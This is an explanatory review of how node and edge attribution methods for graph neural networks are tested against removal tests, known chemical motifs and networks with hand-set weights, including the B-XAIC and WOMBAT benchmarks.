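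The order of the methods depends on how agreement is measured. IG and class removal both rank trash can first in all three runs, while attention always ranks couch first. For the top three classes, however, attention has the highest average overlap with class removal at 0.89, followed by Shapley at 0.67 and IG and saliency at 0.56 each. Chance would give 0.5.

Six classes are too few to support strong conclusions. Of their 720 possible orders, 37 (about 5%) would correlate with any given ranking at 0.77 or more. The three runs aren't independent evidence either, because they use the same office.

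The shared normalisation can also make an explainer agree more closely with class removal, because dividing by class size pushes rare classes up in both rankings. Ranking the classes from rarest to most common, without using the network at all, gives correlations with class removal of 0.60, 0.49 and 0.26. The average of 0.45 is higher than for Shapley or saliency and only slightly lower than for IG. Dividing by class size could also partly explain the result behind Bissessur and colleagues' claim that the network gives less weight to common objects. The undivided values would show how much of each result remains.

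The results are therefore moderate evidence that attention reflects which object classes this network uses. They provide little evidence about how IG, Shapley sampling and saliency would rank elsewhere, and results from a single synthetic office can't show whether attention would still rank first in another building.

### Equal fidelity, different explanations

When two explainers disagree, a removal test may not settle which one to keep, as a study of vehicle routing shows. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one customer after another. The six versions combined a transformer or one of two graph networks with one of two ways of handling constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi compared the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the layers to divide up the output's difference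 from a baseline. The study did not include Shapley sampling or attention weights.

Changing the customer with the highest gradient score altered the network's next choice in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the version. Averaged over all versions, the three explainers were within 0.02 of each other, so they were equally faithful by this measure.

They nevertheless highlighted different kinds of information. In the transformer, the gradient gave about 60% of the total score to capacity and demand, while IG gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. In the graph networks, both ranked geometry first. DeepLIFT gave its largest share to a group of remaining features that includes the state of the route so far. A dispatcher checking why the transformer had picked a customer would therefore see capacity and demand ranked first by the gradient, but delivery times ranked first by IG.

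The removal test can't distinguish between these answers because it changes whole customers. Suppose one explainer gives a customer 0.5 for demand and 0.1 for delivery time, and another gives it 0.1 and 0.5. Both node scores are 0.6, and changing the whole customer has the same effect whichever explainer selected it. To find out which is right, we would have to change the demand and the delivery time separately. The tie is therefore good evidence that the explainers are equally useful for finding influential nodes, but it doesn't show whether their scores for individual features are equally faithful.

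Node rankings can also change with the training seed, even when the explainer stays the same. Afifi applied the gradient to four copies of each network trained from different random seeds, and two copies agreed on the top customer only about half the time. The copies are different models, so faithful scores may differ between them. But Afifi also notes that many customers had similar scores and that the network's choices were often close. When scores are nearly tied, a small change from a new seed or a different explainer can reverse the order. A low correlation between rankings matters more when the nodes that change places have clearly different scores.

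## Testing scores against known motifs in trained models

When explainers disagree and a removal test can't show which is better, we can test them on a task with a known answer. We label graphs by a rule such as "contains a benzene ring", train a network until it predicts the labels almost perfectly, and check how well the node scores pick out the ring, usually by AUROC.

The test removes nothing from the graph, so it avoids the strange fragments that make fidelity hard to interpret. But it assumes the network relies on the ring, and the ADRB2 model showed that a network can predict every label correctly without using the whole motif.

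### Class activation maps and IG in the 2020 benchmark

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues applied this design to four molecular classification tasks. In each task, a molecule was positive if it contained a particular structure or combination of structures: a benzene ring; fluoride and a carbonyl group; an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group; or an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. They added three node-classification tasks on synthetic graphs and a regression task. The regression target was a solubility measure that assigns a fixed weight to each type of atom, and those weights are the correct node scores.

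The molecular datasets contain equal numbers of every combination of the groups in the rule, which blocks the kind of shortcut found in the ADRB2 model. If the rule is "P and Q", a network that detects only P is wrong on every molecule with P but not Q. These molecules make up a quarter of the data, so the network's accuracy is 75% and its AUROC as a classifier is 0.83. The benchmark used only the best 10% of trained models, all with predictive performance above 95%, so none of them can have detected only P.

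The four architectures were GCN, GAT, a message-passing network that also uses bond features, and Graph Nets, which adds a vector shared by the whole graph. The explainers included gradient times input, IG with a null-graph baseline, and attention weights, but not plain saliency or Shapley sampling. They also included class activation maps (CAM), which multiply each node's final representation by the weights of the output layer. If the readout is a sum and the output layer is linear, this gives each final representation's exact contribution to the logit. CAM therefore scores a node's final representation rather than its input features. The difference matters little in this test when most neighbours of a motif atom are also in the motif.

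CAM and IG had the highest AUROC across tasks and architectures, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. CAM and IG also varied least between models with different settings. Scores computed on untrained networks were no better than random on average, so the graph's shape alone didn't produce the good results. Graph Nets gave very uneven results with every explainer, possibly because the architecture's shared vector carries information that can't be attributed to any single node.

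Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues then damaged the training data to see whether each explainer's AUROC fell along with the model's performance. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels of a growing share of the training set. They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, and CAM had the highest values overall. Since τ depends only on order, an explainer whose AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in step with the model gets the maximum τ of 1, though it barely finds the motif. The experiment also can't show what a badly trained network uses instead of the motif.

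The other experiment is more informative because it changes what the network can rely on. The labels depended only on whether a molecule contained group P, but a growing share of the positive training molecules also contained group Q. The networks became worse at recognising P on its own and better at recognising P and Q together. A faithful explainer should therefore highlight Q more as that share grows. CAM and IG followed this shift most consistently, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a high AUROC on a fixed motif.

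### The poor result for attention

Attention performed poorly in this benchmark, but Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried only one way of turning its weights into node scores. The later GATT results support their caution. Most of the other explainers also had a lower AUROC on GAT than on the other architectures, so part of the poor result may come from the model rather than from attention as an explainer.

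*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score each edge from the representations of its two nodes. The paper's comparison takes attention weights from a separately trained attention network but applies the other explainers to a model without attention. A low AUROC for attention could therefore mean that attention is a poor explainer, or that the attention network relied on different nodes. A fair comparison has to run every explainer on the same GAT.

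### Seven tasks on 50,000 molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) presents a larger benchmark that includes saliency and Shapley sampling, which the 2020 benchmark did not. It contains 50,000 drug-like molecules with about 35 atoms each. In three tasks, the model predicts whether a molecule contains a boron atom, a phosphorus atom or any halogen, respectively. In the other four, it predicts whether the molecule contains an indole (two fused rings with nine atoms in total), a PAINS structure (one of a list that tend to cause false positives in drug screening), more than four rings, or a ring with more than six atoms.

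A molecule without boron has no relevant atoms in the boron task, so the AUROC is undefined. For such molecules, the benchmark checks whether the scores are free of outliers. A score is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results for nodes were:

| Explainer | Motif AUROC: GCN | GAT | GIN | No outliers: GCN | GAT | GIN |
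|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| IG | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The right half of the table shows the share of motif-free molecules that passed the outlier test. For GIN, the share was 52% with saliency, 47% with Shapley sampling and 39% with IG. A user would therefore often see a few atoms stand out in a molecule without the motif.

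However, the outlier test can fail a molecule over a tiny difference in scores. If 33 atoms score exactly 0.10 and one scores 0.11, the interquartile range is zero and the molecule fails. Explainers that find nothing can also do well on the test. GraphMask, which learns which edges a model doesn't need, had an AUROC of 0.50 on GIN, no better than chance, but passed on 66% of motif-free molecules.

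For this reason, the average of the two measures, which Proszewska and colleagues use to rank explainers, is misleading. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would get an AUROC of 0.5 and pass every outlier test, so its average would be 0.75, higher than the benchmark's best average of 0.69 for any combination of network and explainer. The two measures are more useful separately, and only the AUROC measures whether an explainer can find the motif.

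### Why saliency can lead

Proszewska and colleagues don't explain why saliency finds motifs better than IG and Shapley sampling. In their results, gradient times input, IG and Shapley sampling are within 0.03 of each other in every architecture, and saliency does better than all three, so the cause is probably something the three share. They all keep the sign of a contribution and, with a zero baseline, ignore features that an atom doesn't have.

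The sign can matter because a network may use a motif atom as evidence against the motif, as long as the rest of the motif outweighs it. Suppose atoms a and b form the motif, c is irrelevant, and the output is 3x_a − x_b + 0.2x_c with every feature at 1:

| Explainer | a | b | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, IG and Shapley, signed | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

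The signed scores describe this model correctly, but they rank b below the irrelevant atom. Ranking the atoms by magnitude would give all four methods a perfect AUROC.

The results for GAT suggest that something like this happened. IG had a mean AUROC of 0.50 there, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, a spread that large means some results were below 0.3. On those tasks, IG tended to rank the motif near the bottom, lower than if it had simply failed to find it.

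Saliency can also benefit from gradients for features that an atom doesn't have. If a network detects indoles, replacing a ring carbon with oxygen would change its output, so the gradient for "oxygen" is large at that carbon. Saliency includes this gradient, while IG and gradient times input multiply it by zero. In the tests by Nerini and colleagues, large gradients for absent features counted against saliency because the aim was to find the features the prediction depended on. Here the aim is only to find the right atoms, and sensitivity to a change of element is a good clue to where the motif is.

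This works only if the gradient is small elsewhere in the molecule. In a linear GCN, the gradient would depend only on position. In a network with ReLUs, the hidden units that respond to a motif can be switched off everywhere else, so they pass back no gradient there. Comparing guided backpropagation with deconvolution, two relatives of saliency, provides a check on this. Both set negative gradients to zero, but only guided backpropagation also blocks gradients at units that are off. Its AUROC on GIN was 0.84, compared with 0.54 for deconvolution. The pattern of active units therefore seems to carry much of the information about where the motif is.

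Saliency leads IG by only 0.02 on GCN. For edges in GIN, all the methods scored closer to chance, with 0.61 for saliency, 0.57 for IG and 0.55 for Shapley sampling. These averages cover only the four tasks with motifs larger than one atom. As the three-atom example shows, matching the motif better doesn't make saliency more faithful.

### How the results change with the architecture and task

The order of saliency and IG is reversed in the infection task of Longa and colleagues. For nodes one or two steps from an infected node, the relevant nodes are those on the path from the infection. The AUROC was:

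| Explainer | GCN | GAT | GIN | ChebNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| IG | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Each ChebNet layer draws on nodes up to several steps away, and GraphSAGE averages over neighbours. IG was ahead in all five architectures, by 0.12 to 0.51, likely because the node features record which nodes are infected. IG assigns importance to features that are present, while the plain gradient can be just as large at a healthy node whose infection would have changed the output.

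IG on node features did badly when the features contained no information. In the Grid task, a graph is positive if it contains a 3 × 3 grid of nodes, and the nodes have no meaningful features. For a network called GraphConv, IG on the node features had an AUROC of 0.097, while IG on the edges, converted to node scores, had 0.975. The edge version also did much better in tests of necessity and sufficiency, with a combined score of 0.769 against 0.131. The network evidently relied on the graph's structure, which IG on node features holds fixed. For such tasks, the choice between nodes and edges can matter more than the choice of explainer.

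Some of the low values occur because the scores rank the motif nodes below the rest of the graph. In a task where one class has either a grid or a house motif and the other has both, saliency on GCN had an AUROC of 0.905 for the first class and 0.139 for the second, and IG had 0.761 and 0.067. An AUROC of 0.067 means that the scores separated the motifs from the other nodes very well, but in reverse order. We would expect signed scores to swap between two classes, but it is less clear why the motif nodes would count against the class that has both motifs. The overall rankings of Longa and colleagues include only the best-explained class for each model, so they don't show these reversals.

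Results also differ on which architectures are easiest to explain. Longa and colleagues found GCN the easiest for graph classification and GIN the hardest, while in B-XAIC the gradient-based explainers mostly did as well or better on GIN. The difference may come from how well the networks learned their tasks, since explainers can hardly locate a motif that the network has not learned to detect. Longa and colleagues discarded every model with a training accuracy below 95%. In B-XAIC, GIN had an F1 of 98% on indoles, compared with 88% for GCN and 67% for GAT.

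Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, tested saliency and IG on a generated graph of 13,150 nodes with house motifs. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the top 25% of nodes and the motifs. The overlap was 0.19 for saliency and 0.14 for IG on both GIN and GCN. Random scores had an overlap of 0.15 on GIN but 0.08 on GCN. Random scores don't depend on the network, so something else must have differed between the two runs, and we can't tell whether IG beat chance. SubgraphX, which searches for the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley-based score, had the highest overlap on both networks, with 0.32 and 0.38.

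### A mismatch between motif and model

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the explainers on molecules. Besides the overlap with the motif, they measured unfaithfulness, which is low if the prediction stays the same when only the selected atoms keep their features:

| Explainer | Benzene: overlap | Benzene: unfaithfulness | Fluoride and carbonyl: overlap | Fluoride and carbonyl: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
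| Random | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.087 | 0.440 |
| Saliency | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| IG | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.008 | 0.466 |

On benzene, IG matched the ring worse than random scores did, yet the atoms it selected preserved the prediction best. SubgraphX matched the ring best, but its atoms preserved the prediction no better than random ones. At least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to what the network used. The network may have relied on atoms outside the ring, or the unfaithfulness test, which measures how well the prediction is preserved, may favour IG because masking features resembles IG's baseline.

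Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a network may use only part of the motif or none of it. A faithful explainer then gets a low score, and an unfaithful one can get a high score. Drawing on that paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe three ways the comparison can go wrong: the graph may contain several patterns that each give the correct label, the network may be a weak predictor, or the motif may be so easy to find that a trivial baseline recovers it.

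### How far high accuracy answers the objection

The usual reply is that a network with nearly perfect accuracy must have learned the rule. Proszewska and colleagues argue this for GIN, though they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it. High accuracy does rule out a weak predictor, provided it is high compared with simple guessing.

The task of detecting large rings shows why this condition matters. Only 5.5% of the molecules have a ring with more than six atoms. If the reported F1 is an average over both classes weighted by their size, a model that always predicts "no" scores about 92%. GIN scored 93%, GCN and GAT scored 91%, and three networks of another type all scored 91.6%. These networks may have learned little about large rings, so a low AUROC on this task is weak evidence against the explainers. Proszewska and colleagues write that GIN's F1 was above 98% on every task, but their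 results show about 93% for both large rings and PAINS.

A network can classify every graph correctly while using only part of the motif. In the Grid task, Longa and colleagues point out that a single square of four nodes is enough to identify a positive graph, because the rest of the graph contains no squares. Suppose a network relies on just one square, and an explainer scores those four nodes 1 and all others 0. Four of the nine grid nodes outrank every irrelevant node and the other five tie with them, so the AUROC is 4/9 + 5/18, or 0.72. This perfectly faithful explainer would do no better than IG did on GIN in B-XAIC.

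A network can also use more than the motif. In another task, the class depends on how many star-shaped motifs are attached to a random graph. Longa and colleagues took networks with about 99% accuracy and gave them the stars alone. Every network predicted the class for three or four stars, even when given only one. This suggests that the rest of the graph contributed to the predictions. However, the networks summed over all nodes and had never processed such small graphs, so the unfamiliar input could also explain the result.

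Another problem is that a two-class classifier needs to recognise only one class. Longa and colleagues call it laziness when a network learns the pattern for one class and predicts the other whenever that pattern is missing. In one of their tasks, a house motif is entirely blue in one class and entirely green in the other. For each combination of network and explainer, at most one class had high scores for both motif match and fidelity. If a network detects blue houses and predicts green whenever there are none, a green house plays no part in the prediction, so importance scores that highlight it are plausible but wrong.

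The 2020 benchmark contains another sign that accurate networks don't always use the motif. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues saw the AUROC of the explanations decline late in training, even when the networks weren't overfitting. Either the networks came to rely on other nodes while still predicting well, or the explainers became worse at describing the networks, and comparing the scores with the motif doesn't show which.

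High accuracy is the most convincing evidence that a network uses the motif when the motif is a single atom. A network that detects boron with an F1 of 99.9% probably uses the boron atom, since there are few other ways to do so well and the motif has no smaller part to use instead. But Proszewska and colleagues found that these tasks were also the easiest for all the explainers, so they don't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones very well. Tasks with rings distinguish them better, but we know less about what the network uses in those tasks.

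We can reduce this doubt by testing the network before the explainers. For each part of the motif, we change one atom or bond so that the rule no longer holds and check whether the prediction changes, as McCloskey and colleagues did with one ADRB2 binder. If the prediction changes every time, the network depends on the whole motif, and an explainer that misses part of it is wrong. This check would have shown that the ADRB2 model didn't depend on the whole motif, despite its perfect accuracy. It can't rule out that the network also uses atoms outside the motif, which is why Matuszek and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of training them.

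## Testing scores on models whose weights are set by hand

If we set every weight of a network by hand, we know its rule before we run any explainer. The network can't have learned a shortcut from training data, so if a motif node scores too low, the error comes from the explainer.

Researchers tested explanations this way before the idea was applied to graphs. An overview from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists linear models, decision trees and small networks with manually set parameters among the models used. Such models are less realistic, because someone has to be able to write the rule down as weights. Even when the weights are known, researchers must still decide which nodes or edges to count as important, and the graph benchmarks differ in how they define this.

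### Node classifiers with a known rule

In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, Monti and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that an explainer should detect whether a model relies on a particular feature to classify a node. They built three types of classifier with known logic and proved that the features they had defined as important are the ones that can change a classification. On synthetic and real graphs, technical details that users could easily overlook often affected the explainers in counterintuitive ways.

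Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, apply the same approach to edges. Their network imitates label propagation, in which each unlabelled node takes the majority label of its neighbours. With two classes, A and B, the first layer subtracts the number of B neighbours from the number of A neighbours, and a sigmoid turns the difference into a probability. A second layer repeats this calculation using the first layer's results.

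Suppose a target has three A neighbours and one B neighbour. The difference is 2, so the probability of A is 0.88. Removing one A edge lowers it to 0.73, and removing any two A edges lowers it to 0.5. Nerini and colleagues call a set of edges important if removing the whole set brings the probability of the predicted class down to 0.5 or less and removing only part of it does not. Every pair of A edges meets this definition, so all three A edges count as important, even though removing any one of them alone would not change the predicted class.

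The B edge counts as unimportant, because removing it only strengthens the prediction. IG would give this edge a negative score of the same size as the positive scores of the A edges, which correctly describes the vote. But the benchmark's axiom requires important edges to have scores of larger magnitude than unimportant ones, so IG would violate it. Ranking by signed score instead puts the B edge last, which is the correct order.

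The experiments include only one of the four main explainers, IG. They measure the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to a few false positives when relevant edges are rare. IG scored 0.995 on Cora, 0.988 on PubMed and 0.921 on OGBN-ArXiv, a larger and denser citation network.

In many of the errors, an explainer gave a high score to an edge leading into a neighbour of the target, although the edge from that neighbour to the target didn't matter. A message along the first edge can't affect the result, because it can reach the target only through the second. When Nerini and colleagues lowered the scores of edges like the first, IG improved to 1.000, 0.998 and 0.969. The correction uses only the scores and the graph, so we could also apply it to trained networks, though these experiments don't show whether it would help there.

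They also found that the size of the weights can matter. On dense graphs, the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution were so close to zero that numerical errors affected them. Multiplying the network's weights by a constant below 1 left every classification unchanged but raised deconvolution to about the level of IG.

### Fourteen networks that detect chemical motifs

WOMBAT uses real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues started with a published list of 4,860 chemical patterns and considered only the 1,655 without rings, because ordinary message passing can't detect some rings. They chose 14 of these as motifs and built a network to detect each one. The smallest motifs have three atoms, and the largest requires a network with seven layers.

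Each network works as a logic circuit. The message from atom w to atom v is a product of three terms:

message = ReLU(x_w · W_from) × ReLU(x_v · W_to) × ReLU(e_wv · W_e)

The first term checks the sender, the second the receiver and the third the bond. If any check fails, its term is zero and so is the message. The receiver adds up its messages, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Each layer does this in parallel for each number in an atom's new representation.

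Pattern 12 is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a bond to some other atom. Its network has one layer with two checks, both of which require a carbon with one hydrogen. Check A is positive if the carbon has a double bond to an oxygen, and check B is positive if it has a single bond to any other atom. The molecule contains the motif if one carbon passes both. For larger motifs, each layer builds on the results of earlier layers. To require at least three neighbours of a given kind, the network adds up their messages and subtracts 2.

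The readout combines the results for all atoms. Let p_v be the product of atom v's final activations, which is positive only if v passes every final check. Matuszek and colleagues tested two readouts:

maximum readout = the largest p_v in the molecule

bounded readout = ReLU(1 − Π ReLU(1 − p_v)), multiplied over all atoms v

The maximum can exceed 1. For real molecules, the bounded readout always gives exactly 0 or 1.

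Each network correctly classified all of the more than five million molecules without its motif, including many that share at least half of the motif's structural fingerprint. It also found every molecule that contained the motif, but the large motifs are rare. Only 24 molecules contained Pattern 3 and 34 contained Pattern 5, so our confidence in the rule for these motifs comes mostly from the weights.

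The benchmark counts the atoms of every copy of the motif as relevant, including those that only have to be "some other atom". With the bounded readout, removing all the relevant atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only them leaves it at 1, so they have the best possible fidelity+ and fidelity−. But if a molecule contains two copies, either one alone is enough to give an output of 1, so counting both is a choice that doesn't follow from the weights.

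### The effect of the readout

The AUROC values, averaged over the 14 networks, were:

| Explainer | Maximum readout | Bounded readout |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Saliency's AUROC fell from 0.972 to chance, although the readout didn't change any decisions. When one atom has p = 1 and all others have p = 0, the input to the first atom's inner ReLU is 1 − 1 = 0, where PyTorch sets the derivative to zero. The derivative for every other atom contains the first atom's factor of 1 − 1, so it is also zero. All atoms therefore tie, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This is the saturation described earlier, and IG avoids it because p is below 1 earlier on its path.

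Someone with access to the network's internal values could avoid the collapse by explaining the largest p_v instead of the final output. Saliency would then produce the results in the first column. For a trained network, the equivalent is to explain a value computed before the step that saturates, if we can find that step.

The maximum readout passes the gradient back to only one copy of the motif, so the atoms of any other copy score zero and tie with the irrelevant atoms. With two separate copies of equal size, the AUROC is 0.75. The effect is largest for Pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, where saliency and IG both had a mean AUROC of 0.870. With the bounded readout, IG rose to 1.000. Shapley sampling had 0.996 and 0.997 with the two readouts, because a second copy gets credit whenever the sampling completes it before the first.

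PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, which learn which edges to keep, failed on nearly every motif. PGExplainer relies on the atoms' final representations, and most of these representations are all zeros in these networks, even inside the motif. It succeeded on Pattern 12 by learning its own shortcut, which was to check only for condition A. Condition A almost always implies condition B, but PGExplainer also gave high scores to the rare ions that satisfy A alone. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of GNNExplainer settings on one molecule with a three-atom motif, and none gave a correct explanation.

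On molecules without the motif, nearly all the explainers passed B-XAIC's outlier test every time, and PGExplainer failed it once in 140,000 molecules. These results are much better than those on the trained B-XAIC networks, but the hand-set networks make the test easy because a missing part of the motif blocks the signal completely.

### An atom that matters only as a fraction

Integrated gradients with the bounded readout ranked the atoms perfectly in all but 214 of 99,029 molecules. Of those 214, 173 were on Pattern 4, where about 15% of molecules had an imperfect ranking. Because the weights are known, we can trace one of these errors through the network.

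Pattern 4 contains a nitrogen bonded to three carbons. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues traced, this nitrogen is also bonded to a fourth carbon, in a methyl group outside the motif. The network handles nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours in separate circuits, because the message from a fourth carbon would otherwise make later counts wrong. One unit detects whether a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours.

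At position α on IG's path, the sender, the receiver and the bond all have the strength α, so each carbon sends the nitrogen a message of α³. The unit adds up the four messages and subtracts 3:

activation = ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The unit's activation is zero until α³ reaches 0.75, at α ≈ 0.91. It is about 0.65 at α = 0.97 and 1 at the end of the path. Once the unit is active, a small increase in any of the four carbons raises its activation by the same amount, whether or not that carbon belongs to the motif. The increase then passes through three more layers to the output. Those layers have their own thresholds, so the methyl group's gradient rises only at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. The gradient over this short stretch is enough to rank the methyl group above two atoms of the motif.

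For a real molecule, the methyl group makes no difference to the output, because the circuit for three carbons detects the motif without it and the circuit for four carbons detects the motif with it. But if we scale the methyl group alone from absent to present, the output drops to zero partway, because a fraction of a methyl group switches off the first circuit but is too little to activate the second.

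So the IG scores correctly reflect the function, including its behaviour at inputs that no molecule can have. More steps would measure the peak more precisely but would not remove it. For the same reason, a ring carbon outside the motif got a high score in two molecules with Pattern 5.

### A network built to mislead IG

Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a network on which IG does much worse. Like the one-layer network described above, it detects Pattern 12, but it has six layers. The first layer includes an extra unit that is active at every atom with a neighbour, so in a real molecule it carries almost no information. The next four layers only copy the earlier results forward, and each copy requires a neighbour where the extra unit is active. The last layer checks for the motif.

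Real molecules always meet the requirement, so the copying doesn't affect the decision. But along the integrated gradients path, the extra unit has a fractional value that depends on the surrounding atoms. Each copying layer multiplies the signal by values from one step further away, so atoms outside the motif receive gradient.

The mean AUROC was still 0.97, but the ranking was perfect in only 7.6% of molecules, compared with all 9,999 on the one-layer network. A high mean AUROC can therefore hide frequent ranking errors. With three relevant atoms and 20 irrelevant ones, there are 60 pairs, so one irrelevant atom that outranks two relevant ones lowers the AUROC only to 0.97. The top three atoms would still include that irrelevant one.

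This is the ab and ab² problem in a complete GNN. With whole atoms as players and a zero baseline, exact Shapley values would be the same for both networks, and each of the three motif atoms would get 1/3 when the motif occurs once. The network doesn't show how often trained networks contain such redundant computation. Matuszek and colleagues suspect that IG's errors could be larger in ordinary GNNs than in their main networks, because ordinary messages don't pass through checks that block irrelevant atoms.

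### Shapley sampling on large motifs

Shapley sampling does not use fractional atoms, but it has to estimate its scores from a limited number of orders. The numbers of perfect rankings with the bounded readout included:

| Motif | IG | Shapley sampling, 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,621 of 7,660 | 85 of 100 |
| Pattern 2 | 236 of 236 | 57 of 94 |
| Pattern 3 | 22 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Pattern 4 | 964 of 1,137 | 60 of 100 |
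| Pattern 5 | 29 of 31 | 20 of 31 |
| Pattern 12 | 9,999 of 9,999 | 100 of 100 |

The mean AUROC was still 0.964 for Pattern 3, the largest motif. Each order credits only the last motif atom added, so an atom that is never last in 100 orders scores zero and ties with the irrelevant atoms. Using more orders improved the results, especially for the larger motifs.

The number of orders can't fully explain this, though. If whole atoms are the players in a motif of 16 atoms, about the size of Pattern 3, the chance that a given atom is never last in 100 orders is (15/16)^100, or about 0.2%. All 16 atoms should get credit in about 97% of molecules, far more than the 3 in 22 that Matuszek and colleagues found.

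The Shapley sampling treated each feature as a separate player, including bond features. When a bond is the last piece to join, no atom gets credit for that order. An atom that can be any element may also need only one of its two features to pass its check, so it rarely joins last. These details probably explain most of the gap. If so, grouping each atom's features and keeping the bonds fixed would help more than sampling more orders.

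### Nodes that matter only through their links

As noted earlier, zeroing an atom's features in the 14 main networks is the same as deleting the atom, which isn't true of most GNNs. To see whether their findings hold for a more conventional network, Matuszek and colleagues hand-set the weights of one with a GINEConv layer, a version of GIN that adds bond features to the messages:

new x_v = MLP(x_v + Σ ReLU(x_w + e_wv)), summed over the neighbours w of v

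MLP stands for a small neural network. The task is to detect molecules that contain both a fluorine bonded to another atom and a carbonyl group, which is a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. Two units do the work, and each reaches at least tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 when its group is present. The readout takes each unit's maximum over the atoms, adds the two maxima, subtracts 1.51 and applies a sigmoid. With both groups the probability is above 0.5, and with only one it stays below 0.4. The network made no mistakes on about a million molecules. The explainers did much worse than before:

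| Explainer | Mean AUROC | Perfect rankings | Passed the outlier test on negative molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.79 | 3 of 9,999 | 6% |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0 of 9,999 | 23% |
| IG | 0.71 | 0 of 9,999 | 15% |
| Shapley sampling | 0.65 | 0 of 100 | 36% |

Four atoms are relevant when each group occurs once: the fluorine, its neighbour, and the carbon and oxygen of the carbonyl group. The unit for fluorine becomes active at the neighbour, which has to exist to receive the fluorine's message. The neighbour's own features add nothing, so if we set them to zero, the node still receives the message and the output doesn't change. IG, gradient times input and Shapley sampling therefore give the neighbour no credit.

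They also give none to the oxygen, because its vector equals the baseline in this network, as mentioned earlier. The oxygen too matters because it receives a message. Two of the four relevant atoms therefore tie with the irrelevant ones, so the AUROC is 0.75 even if the other two rank first. The measured values are somewhat lower, partly because the maximum readout again credits only one copy of each group.

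The neighbour shows that the benchmark and the explainers measure different things. IG measures how much an atom's features contributed, so a score of zero is right for this atom. The benchmark's list of relevant atoms also includes those whose presence is necessary. To give them credit, an explainer has to remove nodes or links. Matuszek and colleagues suggest masking the graph's connections, and Shapley sampling with deleted nodes would be another way. If we delete the neighbour, no atom receives the fluorine's message and the output falls. For the oxygen, Matuszek and colleagues also suggest running IG on the atoms' vectors with a different baseline, but this wouldn't help with the neighbour, whose vector usually isn't zero.

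Saliency came first, but not for a reason that suggests it is faithful. It gave the oxygen a high score because changing that atom to another element would affect the output, although the gradient for the oxygen feature itself is zero. Matuszek and colleagues call this success seemingly accidental. We can confirm the mechanism here from the weights, and it may also explain saliency's lead in B-XAIC. Saliency still missed the fluorine's neighbour.

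The last column also needs careful reading, because many molecules that lack one group contain the other, which does raise the output. A faithful explainer should give that group higher scores, but the outlier test counts those scores as a failure.

### How far the results carry over

These results don't cover attention weights, because neither the WOMBAT networks nor the label-propagation network has attention layers. Nerini and colleagues propose building hand-set models that imitate attention, which would allow the same kind of test. Until someone builds them, the evidence on attention comes from trained models, where we don't know the rule the model follows.

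There is less evidence on Shapley sampling, which was tested on at most 100 molecules containing each motif, compared with up to 10,000 for the gradient methods. The set of motifs is also narrow, leaving out rings and common groups such as alcohols, primary amines, nitriles and ureas.

IG's near-perfect result depends on a favourable design, because a zero-feature baseline in the main networks represents an empty molecule. On the GINEConv network, where zeroing features doesn't remove an atom, IG fell from 0.999 to 0.71. The task differed as well as the architecture, so we can't use the size of the drop to predict how IG would perform on a trained GNN.

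For these reasons, Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT mainly as a leaderboard. Changing only the readout reduced saliency from matching IG to chance level, yet saliency outscored IG on the GINEConv network. The hand-set networks are better suited to showing that a particular error can happen and tracing its cause. We still need trained models to learn how common the error is.
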